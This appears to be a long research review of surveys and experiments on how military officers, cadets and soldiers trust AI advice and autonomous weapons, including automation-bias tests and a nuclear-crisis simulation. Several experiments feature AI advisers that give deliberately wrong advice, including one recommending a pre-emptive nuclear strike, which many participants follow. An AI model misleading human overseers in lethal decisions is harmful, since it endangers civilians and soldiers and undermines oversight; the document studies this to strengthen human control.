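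Only 3.3% of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a robot when a human operator controlled every function. This rose to 6% when the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions under human control. Willingness was much lower for the third robot, which could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within a defined area, with only 51.7% willing or somewhat willing to deploy with it. The fourth robot could use force independently, and 41.9% of navy midshipmen, 48.2% of army cadets and 50% of air force cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to serve beside it.

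In Galliott and Wyatt's survey, about 47% of cadets were unwilling to deploy with the fourth robot, weighting the three services by size, and no service had more than half unwilling. Galliott and Wyatt nevertheless write that a majority, and in their conclusion a "significant majority", would not deploy with it. Many of the other cadets were unsure, and only 13.2% of all respondents were fully willing. They also count 189 of 365 army cadets, or almost 52%, as uncomfortable with the third robot, but that total includes the 16.4% who were uncertain. About 35% were unwilling.

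The cadets' reasons were mostly practical. More than 86% rated the accuracy of targeting and identification as an important risk, and 83% said the same of safety. Loss of human control was important to 75.5%, while only 59.4% rated accountability as important. The cadets found protecting civilians, allies and their own side the most persuasive benefit. An objection to machines killing people would presumably persist despite a good safety record. But a cadet who worries mainly about accuracy may well stop worrying after a year of watching a system get things right, which is when people tend to check it less.

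A few cadets objected to arrangements that their armed forces already use. Some 3.3% were unwilling to deploy with a robot under full human control, and another 24 cadets were uncertain. Galliott and Wyatt point out that the descriptions of the less independent robots would fit remotely operated gun turrets and the Phalanx, an automatic naval gun that shoots down missiles at close range. They doubt that the same cadets would refuse to serve in a unit with this equipment, and suspect that the idea of a robot with lethal force put some of them off. If so, cadets who refused on the questionnaire may change their minds during their first posting.

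In 2023, American cadets rated their trust in randomly assembled systems, whereas Australian cadets said in 2019 whether they would go to war with a robot. Each group might have answered as the other did if given the other's questions, so the results don't show that American cadets trust machines more than Australian cadets do.

### Finnish and British officers, and soldiers in the field

For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025, before and after two years of rapid progress in AI. In all, 134 officers replied, 69% of those invited. They came from every branch of the defence forces and from the Border Guard, and typically had ten to fifteen years of service. They rated their agreement with six statements on a five-point scale, and about two-thirds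 added written comments.

Officers responded to the statement that advanced AI could independently manage limited and precisely defined military operations, "including giving orders to soldiers". Many answered that a person must make decisions about human lives and lethal force, and be held responsible for them. Others would let AI give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. Some thought AI could issue an order just as well as a human when there was practically no alternative to the action, but officers who hold this view might search less carefully for alternatives.

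Another statement, closer to the problem of a warning crew, was that the officer could "directly rely on the common operational picture generated by an AI system", meaning a shared display of where all the forces are. Many agreed, provided the system had been thoroughly tested, had proved reliable in practice and used logic they could understand. Some thought that AI would make fewer mistakes than a single human. Others said they had limited trust for now but might come to trust it more, and many still wanted a person to interpret the picture. These conditions are sensible, but an officer on duty usually has to take someone else's word that the system meets them.

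The Finnish answers also changed over time. The officers had to say whether the armed forces should restrict AI to routine data collection and monitoring. In autumn 2025, answers shifted markedly against any such limit, and most favoured using AI as widely as possible. Officers argued that restrictions would give the adversary an advantage. Turunen and Keinonen conclude that military necessity was the main influence on these attitudes, and that a small country cannot insist on moral superiority if doing so gives its enemy a significant advantage. The two surveys covered different classes of students, so part of the change could reflect differences between the classes.

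The wording probably encouraged acceptance. The officers had to assume that the law posed no obstacle and that other NATO members had approved a similar solution, which removed two common reasons for refusing. The paper describes the officers' main condition as keeping a "human on the loop", but many of their comments describe a human who has the last word, which is closer to a human in the loop.

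The evidence on British officers is thinner. Lushenko cites a 2025 study of senior officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College by Miron and colleagues. By his account, the officers based their attitudes on a defined set of factors much like those in his own experiment, regardless of whether the AI was for tactical, operational or strategic decisions. This suggests that officers in the two countries worry about similar things, but not necessarily that they would set the same limits.

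*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a US Army laboratory's attempt to find out how certain a machine's output would have to be before a soldier acted on it. The researchers collected answers from December 2023 to September 2024, partly from soldiers who had just finished field exercises. Most respondents were American, and the researchers did not single out officers. In one questionnaire, 88 people gave opinions in their own words on lethal autonomous weapons, ranging from never using them to letting AI identify, choose and attack targets. In written answers, soldiers asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100%, with no chance of friendly fire.

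In two much smaller questionnaires, with 22 and 10 respondents, soldiers said how much confidence an AI would have to report before they acted against a target. The average answer was between 70% and 80%. If the action was firing and the AI's reported confidence was accurate, a soldier with that threshold would be treating wrongly firing as roughly two to four times as bad as wrongly holding fire. Both conditions are doubtful, since the questions covered several stages of an attack and an AI can report high confidence when it is wrong. The researchers urge caution about the thresholds because so few people answered.

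Soldiers who described the weapon they wanted asked for near-perfect accuracy, while those who had to name the reported confidence at which they would act settled for much less. These answers are compatible because accuracy and reported confidence are different measures. But a commander who read only the written answers might expect soldiers to reject a recommendation that came with 75% confidence, when many of them would apparently have acted on it.

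None of these researchers surveyed Chinese, Russian, Israeli or Indian officers. Comparable surveys may exist out of public view or in other languages. Turunen and Keinonen describe the public research on officers' attitudes as scarce and name only the American and Australian work as precedents. Conclusions about "officers" therefore rest on surveys from the United States and a few of its allies, and leave out most nuclear-armed states.

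### How the public compares

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of the general public that does include China. The polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each from China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three of the uses were non-lethal, such as analysing satellite images to find supply routes. The three lethal uses were finding potential targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

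In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones and rated the fully autonomous system lowest. Its average approval fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89 out of 7. The senior American officers also rated autonomous systems lower than the alternatives, but above neutral on average. Military training may therefore shape the officers' view of human control less than one would expect, although trust and appropriateness ratings cannot be compared exactly.

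Earlier polls found much more hostility. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2019 survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an advocacy coalition, in which 59% of 1,000 Australians opposed autonomous weapons and 16% supported them. They also describe a 2016 American experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in which opposition fell from 48% to 27% when people read that the weapons would protect US soldiers and work better than remotely operated ones. The weapons were equally autonomous in both cases, so people apparently answered differently because they had something to gain, as an officer under attack very much does.

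Jungherr and colleagues also measured how far people objected to lethal autonomy on principle, asking how much they agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Agreement with such statements was almost unrelated to people's ratings of the six uses taken together. It did predict lower approval of the fully autonomous system (standardised effect −0.17), but a belief that AI benefits society predicted higher approval far more strongly (0.74). Even within one questionnaire, then, people's stated principles only weakly predicted their opinion of a specific weapon.

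People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some respondents may not want their country to go without AI because they think it is dangerous. Finnish officers made much the same argument about Russia. Worry about AI could therefore be a very misleading survey measure of willingness to override it.

In the public survey, only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people within the same country. Chinese and Taiwanese respondents were more favourable overall and distinguished less sharply between lethal and non-lethal uses. These results cannot fill the gap in the evidence on Chinese officers, because the survey did not test how military selection and training affect officers' views.

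Across the surveys, soldiers and civilians become less comfortable as a machine gains independence, and their comfort drops most when it can kill. Military respondents care a great deal about accuracy and protecting civilians. The share of people who would set a firm limit varies between surveys, and responses can range from broad acceptance to near-majority refusal depending on whether the question is about trust, approval or personally going into combat beside a robot.

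### What a questionnaire leaves out

Officers have reasons to give the answer their profession expects. Military doctrine stresses human judgment, so an officer who wrote that she would follow the machine without checking would be admitting to poor practice. Senior leaders also praise AI, which gives officers a reason to say they trust it. Lushenko expects such pressures to be powerful in the armed forces because commanders set the culture in which subordinates adopt new technology. A conjoint experiment reduces the problem somewhat because respondents judge nine changing features at once and don't have to state their view of autonomy directly, whereas the Australian and Finnish researchers asked about it openly.

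The respondents also may not represent the people who operate these systems. War college and general staff students have done well in their careers and will mostly go on to command or plan. The person watching a radar is likely to be more junior and to have specialist training, and none of these researchers singled out missile-warning or air-defence crews. In Finland, 31% of those invited did not reply, and officers with strong views about AI may have been more likely to take part.

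The systems were also imaginary, so there was no fact about whether they deserved trust. In the podcast, the philosopher Adam Henschke stressed that trusting a system is different from the system being worthy of trust. A rating of 0.68 could be too high or too low, depending on the radar. Lushenko accepts that combining features at random produced some odd systems, such as a communications relay that causes civilian deaths, but argues that this oddness resembles the uncertainty of military planning. Mezzacappa and colleagues recommend asking soldiers about specific systems after they have used them, so that the answers depend less on "abstract theoretical speculations".

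The researchers also could not track changes in attitude, because each respondent answered only once, before any long run of correct alerts or any embarrassing mistake. Lushenko notes that users who start with high trust in AI tend to lose it as the system underperforms. Some soldiers in the American field survey thought people would have to stay close to an AI system and watch it with extra vigilance to make sure it worked correctly, but the survey could not show how long people would stay that vigilant.

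The last omission is time pressure. Lushenko acknowledges that "my survey instrument does not approximate the stressors of crisis decision-making", and gives lack of sleep and anxiety as examples. He considered one to ten minutes a reasonable time to complete the whole survey, so some officers may have rated each system in a few seconds. But they were free to take longer, no alarm interrupted them, and nobody was waiting for their answer.

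## Experiments in which people identify targets with machine advice

Researchers who invent the targets know which ones are hostile, so they can count how often people accept a machine's wrong advice. Most participants have been members of the public, students or cadets. A few experiments, including one with live ammunition, have used soldiers, and hardly any have used officers.

### One trial of the aircraft task

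Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. Participants learned to tell the two apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Ten real rounds followed, five easier and five harder.

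In each round, the participant sees a picture of a partly hidden aircraft and has 10 seconds, or 7 in some rounds, to classify it. Suppose she chooses "friendly". She then reads that an AI algorithm has identified the aircraft as an enemy, and that the algorithm "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions". Her first answer is shown again, and she can keep "friendly" or switch to "enemy" as her final answer.

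In other rounds the adviser is a human analyst, and either kind of adviser may be described as "still undergoing testing". In one condition out of nine, the participant gets no advice. She reads that her team could not reach her, and her first answer is final.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was correct only about half the time. They did not tell the participants this. With only two possible answers, random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, regardless of the participant's skill.

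Participants had a time limit for their first answer, but the researchers describe none for the second, which participants gave after seeing the machine's advice. A deadline on the second answer might well have led to fewer switches, as it usually did in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

### What 9,000 adults did with the advice

The sample had about 1,000 people each from Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Chinese and Russian participants were all city residents. People switched their answer after receiving advice in 23% of rounds. Since the advice contradicted them about half the time, they switched in roughly 46% of disagreements, assuming that few people switched when the advice matched their answer.

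After AI advice, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when the algorithm was well tested. Those who got every practice picture right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every one wrong. The skilled group switched 20% of the time when the algorithm was well tested and 16% when it was still in testing, while people with low practice scores switched at similar rates for both.

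Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining a short quiz, general familiarity and practical experience. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice rose from 20% at the bottom of the scale to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. They explain the curve by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. On this account, novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and well-informed people know when to check it.

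The curve comes from a regression in which a background score of B changes the log-odds of switching by:

1.289B − 1.547B²

This expression peaks at B = 0.42 and falls below zero near the top of the scale. The 16% figure is for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where the expression gives between 19% and 20%. The best-informed participants therefore switched about as often as the least informed. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

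The curve also includes every switch, whether the person corrected an error or was misled by the machine. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone that close to guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The curve therefore shows who changes their answer, but it is only a loose measure of who relies on the machine too much.

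One result in the paper's appendix is about accuracy. When people who had done badly during practice switched their answers after AI advice, the switch was an improvement around 50% of the time for those with little background in AI and nearly 70% of the time for those with the most. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps people use advice well, though only for this group.

The effect of attitudes is less clear. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who feel more positive about AI are more likely to follow it. Yet in all four of their regressions that include a score for attitudes to AI, its coefficient is negative, and in one it is significant at the 5% level. They don't state whether a higher score means a more positive attitude. If it does, people who liked AI more switched slightly less, with their other characteristics held constant.

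### The same task at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They had invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny amount of course credit for completing the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample, from all nine countries, who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

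The researchers measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. In the harder rounds, one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so even a careful person might have been unable to catch the machine's mistake.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
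| Person followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Person "rejected" correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But the first three rows use a different denominator from the last, which makes the risk look smaller in one than in the other.

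The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and following it could not have caused an error. According to the paper, the counts cover rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals seem too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice of any kind, and the table has 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the table has 1,592.

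About half of the rounds had wrong advice. Dividing the same counts by half the totals gives 7.8% for cadets and 18.0% for the public, close to the last row of the table. Kahn and colleagues calculated that row with a logistic regression, which models how the odds of an outcome depend on several factors at once. They included only rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and beliefs about AI. The 95% confidence interval is 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. These figures are the appropriate ones for estimating how often a person accepts a machine's error.

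These figures may understate the difference between cadets and the public. Wrong advice can make an answer worse only if the first answer was right, and cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right while the public got 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up a correct answer about 11% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public about 35%.

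The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. If the advice was correct in half of the rounds, then 45% of all rounds is about 90% of the rounds with correct advice. A rejection rate that high is hard to believe. Most likely, the count includes people who had no advice to reject because they were already right and the AI gave the same answer.

The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often people switched when correct advice contradicted them. For cadets, such advice would have come in about 59 rounds, and they switched in about 29, or half. For the public, it would have come in about 380 rounds, and they switched in about 78, or a fifth. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed accuracy of people's first answers, which may have risen after practice. If cadets were right first time in only 60% of rounds, they accepted 28% of the corrections. Still, two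 groups with almost the same reported "algorithm aversion" could have treated good advice very differently. Kahn and colleagues infer that both groups were more inclined to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, but the published counts can't support that comparison.

### What people believed about AI and what they did

Participants in both groups also rated seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting" and "I find artificial intelligence sinister". Kahn and colleagues combined the answers into a score for beliefs about AI. In the regression on rounds where the machine's advice was wrong, the score did not predict who would follow that advice (coefficient 0.071, standard error 0.116).

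A coefficient of 0.071 means that one more unit of favourable belief multiplies the odds of following wrong advice by 1.07. The standard error gives a 95% interval for this multiplier of about 0.86 to 1.35. For a member of the public with an 18% chance of following wrong advice, one more unit could change that chance to anywhere from 16% to 23%. The result rules out a strong link but not a modest one.

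On average, cadets scored slightly higher on trust in AI than the public (0.61 against 0.59), but they followed its errors less than half as often. The trust score would therefore not have helped a commander decide which group to assign to the task.

Cadets differed from the public in one answer. Among the public, people who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Among cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points. This question is closer to the task than one about whether AI is exciting, but the researchers did not report whether answers to it alone predicted behaviour.

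### Whether training explains the cadets' results

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education probably made the difference, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. West Point teaches every cadet something about military technology and working with AI. Cadets also know that they may soon use such systems in combat.

The study's best evidence is how cadets responded to the description of the adviser. They switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while whether the adviser was AI or human made no significant difference. Young members of the public hardly responded to either detail. A good course on military AI would teach people to pay attention to whether a system has been tested.

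Other results fit the explanation less well. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, people with more of it should have made fewer errors, but background in AI predicted errors no better than beliefs did (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116). Skill at the practice task didn't predict errors either, so neither measure explains why the cadets differed.

Some of the difference may come from a general reluctance among cadets to change their answers, which would make them less likely to follow wrong advice but also less likely to accept a correction. Across all kinds of advice, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

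The two groups also differed in ways other than training. West Point selects its students, and the cadets' survey came from their own course director. A polling company surveyed the public, and some respondents may have clicked through without much thought, which would explain why their practice score was so close to guessing. The cadets were 72% male and all at an American institution, while the public group was 43% male and came from nine countries.

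The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many students were using chatbots regularly. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft by its wings does not depend on knowing about new technology, and that most people's understanding of AI is still shallow. This is a fair defence of the picture task, but it is weaker for how people responded to the advice, because three years of catching chatbots in errors might make anyone slower to accept a machine's suggestion.

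Comparing the cadets with American students of the same age, tested in the same month, would remove several of these differences. Testing cadets before and after the relevant courses would be better still. The experiment shows that one group of future officers resisted wrong advice well in a short task, but not that West Point taught them to or that they will still do so as lieutenants.

### Advice from a robot about whom to kill

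Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Participants imagined that they were controlling an armed drone. They saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

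The researchers reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, and a robot introduced itself as fallible. In each of the 12 trials, the participant answered and rated her confidence, and then the robot gave its opinion. It disagreed at random in half of the trials. The participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

In the first experiment, with 135 people from a university, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed their identification in 67.3% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Decisions about the missile changed at similar rates. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen, and a talkative humanoid was only slightly more persuasive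 than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong propensity to overtrust unreliable AI. They suggest that participants might have worked out that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. But two people who are each right 72% of the time, and whose errors are independent, disagree in 40% of cases, or about five trials in 12, and the robot disagreed in six. Participants also never found out who had been right, so they had almost no way to discover that the robot's advice was random.

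Participants also had reason to doubt their own memory. In the first experiment, people who switched to the robot's answer had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49%, compared with 66% for those who didn't switch. In the second, participants rated the robot's ability at the task as 3.78 out of 5 and their own as 2.85. Anyone who believed the robot was better should have switched, but participants were wrong to believe this when they knew very little about the robot.

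Unlike at West Point, opinions predicted behaviour. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse both their identifications and their decisions to fire. They were rating the particular machine that had advised them, whereas the West Point statements were about AI in general. But they gave these ratings after the task, and some may have rated the robot highly because they had just deferred to it.

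Participants were slightly less willing to reverse a judgment that the target was civilian than one that it was hostile, which suggests that they took the imagined killing seriously. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task did not resemble real military targeting and was not particularly stressful. Participants could also take as long as they liked to answer.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of experiment, in which cadets gave way to a robot about half the time. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked through command exercises with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war in which saving more civilians meant losing more soldiers, and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths.

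The adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which sacrificed all the civilians. Of the 62 cadets, 30 then changed their answer, 49% of those with the robot adviser and 48% of those with the human one. The adviser next recommended protecting civilians even though more soldiers would die, and 28 of the 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

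A dilemma like this has no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show automation bias. It also had no control group that answered three times without advice, and some people change their minds when asked again. But the cadets had three months to get to know their adviser, far longer than participants had in any of the target experiments, and many who followed it once followed it again when it reversed its advice.

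### Soldiers with identification aids

Armies began experimenting with automated identification long before the current interest in AI, mainly to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. In a typical system, a soldier points a device on the rifle at a person and sends a signal. If the person is wearing a working transponder, the device reports "friend". If not, it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

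In an early laboratory study, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues showed college students pictures of terrain that sometimes contained a camouflaged soldier, and gave them an automated aid whose reliability varied (*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 2001). Kogler reports that the students relied on the aid too heavily more often than they relied on it too little, even when it was often wrong, and that they were not especially sensitive to how reliable it was (*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 2003).

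Kogler then tested 12 American military police soldiers on a firing range with live ammunition. Targets popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds, ten in enemy camouflage and five in friendly camouflage. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and had either no identification aid, a perfect one, or one that recognised only three of the five friendly targets. They knew which aid they had.

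With no aid and the darkest goggles, soldiers shot an average of 3.4 of the five friendly targets. With the perfect aid, they shot none in 180 presentations. With the imperfect aid, they shot significantly more friendly targets than with the perfect aid when they wore either of the two darker pairs of goggles, but not when they wore the clearest pair.

The imperfect aid reported "unknown" for all ten enemies and two of the friends, so a target with that label had a one in six chance of being friendly. A soldier who fired at every "unknown" would have shot two friends out of five, a poor result, but better than the soldiers managed by eye in the dark. Relying on the flawed aid was reasonable when they could see almost nothing, but it meant they repeated its errors, which they could catch only when they had evidence of their own.

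After each run, the soldiers reported how much they had relied on the aid and how much on their own eyes. They reported relying more on the aid when they wore darker goggles. But the balance they reported did not differ significantly between the perfect aid and the imperfect one, even though they knew which they were using. With 12 soldiers, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

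Soldiers took 1.9 seconds on average to consult the aid, but they fired their first shot at enemy targets after 3.3 seconds with it and 3.4 seconds without it. They apparently made up the time by deciding faster. The aid did not cause them to miss more enemies. Kogler had watched soldiers shoot based on an unreliable aid's report more than twenty years before Kahn and colleagues described the West Point results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

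*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) describes a better measure of reliance, which Wang, Jamieson and Hollands developed in Canada using signal detection theory. On Kogler's range, for example, the odds that a target is hostile are 10 to 5 before a soldier consults the aid and 10 to 2 after the imperfect aid returns "unknown". The soldier should then be readier to fire, by an amount that one can calculate. A larger change in readiness means the soldier relies on the aid too much, and a smaller change means too little.

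In their first experiment, participants who believed that the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but the direct link between believing it reliable and relying on it was weak. Participants were also poor at estimating the aid's reliability. When the researchers told them how reliable it was, they relied on it to about the right degree. Bryant does not say that these participants were soldiers, but the finding suggests that an armed force could help soldiers rely on an aid appropriately simply by telling them how reliable it is, provided that the force knows the true figure under combat conditions.

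The second experiment varied how participants activated the aid and how it presented its answer. These changes affected how much participants trusted the aid, but generally not how much they relied on it when deciding whether to shoot. In a third experiment, participants relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display combined the identification with its reliability.

*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* found a similar mismatch in the opposite direction, with features of the automation strongly affecting how well people found and identified targets but having less effect on how much they said they trusted it. People may be unable to report a machine's effect on their performance in a questionnaire because they don't notice it.

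Expectations also affect identification when no machine offers an opinion. In another Canadian experiment that Bryant describes, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided which figures were hostile. Before some of the patrols, they read that the area was dangerous. After reading this, they reported more figures as hostile and mistook friends or neutrals for enemies slightly more often, but they did not get significantly better at finding real enemies. An officer who has read an alarming intelligence summary may be similarly ready to see a threat when a machine wrongly warns of one.

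Later Canadian research examined maps that show where friendly troops are. Ho, Tombu and colleagues (2018), in *Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers*, had 36 participants lead a section of soldiers in a computer simulation, with accurate tracking, inaccurate tracking or none. Participants engaged the enemy faster when they had tracking. Speed is an advantage if the map is right, but it leaves less time to notice that a friendly unit is not where the map shows it.

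Soldiers operating real equipment sometimes rely too little on its automation. Schaefer describes crews who operated armed robotic vehicles in live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. The crews often achieved qualifying gunnery scores, but they reported fairly low to moderate trust and chose to do many tasks by hand. Holbrook's participants, who deferred to an unfamiliar robot in a ten-minute game, may therefore be a poor guide to how a crew behaves when it is responsible for where its rounds land.

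### Navy teams under stress

The largest programme with officers was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which the US Navy began after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Through the 1990s, its researchers put naval teams in simulated ship command centres, where the teams had to identify ambiguous aircraft and ships under time pressure while reports kept arriving. The programme was not set up to measure automation bias.

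The programme's interviews with officers about past incidents suggested that they spent most of their effort working out what was happening. They usually recognised a familiar pattern and acted on it, and seldom compared options. An officer who decides like this will overrule a display if something about the contact doesn't fit the pattern, but may see no reason to check again if the pattern came from the display itself.

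TADMUS researchers used these findings to design displays that show the evidence for and against a threat, and to train teams to share information and question early assessments. Their work comes closer to the conditions of a real engagement than any other in this field. But they were testing whether training and displays improved a team's decisions, so their results don't show how often officers in general reject a machine's wrong identification.

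The 2025 and 2026 experiments on military decisions with AI advice tested cadets. As far as the public record shows, nobody has repeated the aircraft task with serving officers.

### Changing an answer and stopping a weapon

The experiments also differ in what a person had to do to reject the machine.

| Experiment | Participants | Machine's part | How a person rejected it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
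| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | Public; cadets | Gave an opinion after the person had answered | Kept the first answer | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students; public | Gave an opinion before a simulated missile decision | Kept the first answer, or chose against the robot's advice | None |
| Kogler | Soldiers | Reported "friend" or "unknown" | Held fire on an "unknown", or fired on a "friend" | 3 to 4 seconds per target |

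In the aircraft task, participants answered before seeing the machine's advice, and their answer stood unless they changed it. Swaroop and colleagues found in their timed puzzles that answering first protects people against the machine's errors. Officers often see the machine's classification first. If the display had labelled the aircraft from the start, the figure for cadets would probably have been higher than 8.3%.

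Holbrook's participants and Kogler's soldiers had to decide whether to use force, which is closer to what a human in the loop does when giving or withholding approval. Kogler's soldiers decided under time pressure and could not take back a shot. No experiment here had a human on the loop, so the rates of switching cannot show how often people would have stopped a weapon in time.

The aircraft task also did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this. The round ended when no advice arrived. Kogler's experiment with an imperfect aid came closer to testing these errors, because the aid's mistake was failing to signal a friend, and the soldiers had to notice the friend themselves. A missile-warning crew has a harder problem, because without an alert they have no particular moment at which to look.

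The advice was also wrong far more often than any army would accept. In the aircraft task and Holbrook's simulation it was deliberately worthless, and Kogler's imperfect aid failed to identify two in five friendly targets. An officer might use a system for a year before it made a serious error. The participants had no time to get used to a machine that was nearly always right, so they probably found it easier to stay alert than such an officer would.

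Outside the Navy's programme, people mostly decided alone. The "team" in the aircraft task was a line of text. Nobody had a commander who had already accepted the machine's assessment, or a subordinate who might question it. A second person could catch an error the first missed, but could also make it harder to object, and these experiments don't show which happens more often.

Finally, the participants' answers had almost no consequences. The cadets earned their course credit for finishing the survey, however many aircraft they identified correctly. Kogler's soldiers fired real bullets, but at metal-and-foam silhouettes. No participant risked a career or a comrade's life by answering wrongly, and holding fire never exposed anyone to attack.

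## Experiments and war games on nuclear launch decisions

No leader has ever ordered a nuclear launch in response to a warning, so researchers simulate crises and count how many players launch. In these simulations, unlike in the target-identification experiments, a player who rejects a true warning loses cities or the missiles meant to deter the attack.

### A false warning from a trusted machine

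In an experiment for an undergraduate thesis, 113 participants faced roughly Petrov's situation, in which a machine warned of an attack that the other evidence did not support. Each participant played through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. In each crisis, they read 25 early-warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch, and decided whether to strike first. Some indicators were reassuring, such as a report of no abnormalities. Others were alarming, such as a report that enemy communications had suddenly gone almost silent, possibly because the enemy had switched to secure channels before attacking.

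Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but the experimenter controlled it. After each of the first four crises, everyone learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI's assessment roughly matched the outcome every time for one group, while for the other it once gave an unreasonably high risk to a quiet situation.

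In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look dangerous, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Probable number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI had been right in all four earlier crises | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI had been wrong in one earlier crisis | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The thesis summary gives only percentages, but these group sizes fit them and add up to 113. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two is wide, from about 5 to 41 percentage points. The result is fairly good evidence that a trusted AI raised the launch rate, but weak evidence that it more than tripled the rate.

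The AI supposedly based its assessments on the same 25 indicators that participants could read, so it had no extra information. But participants had only about four seconds per indicator, and someone who had skimmed the list might reasonably have wanted the AI's reading as well. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show how much it affected their decisions.

Participants also needed little certainty to launch. Across all the crises, they became as likely as not to strike once they put the chance of an attack at about 61%. In signal detection terms, this threshold meant they treated a nuclear strike on a country that was not about to attack as only 1.6 times as bad as failing to pre-empt a real attack. The AI's figure of 67% was just above the threshold, so anyone who adopted it as their own estimate would have been inclined to launch even without the recommendation.

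A single earlier failure by the AI brought the launch rate back down to that of people with no AI. The thesis recommends showing nuclear operators simulated failures during training, which would be cheap and easy to try.

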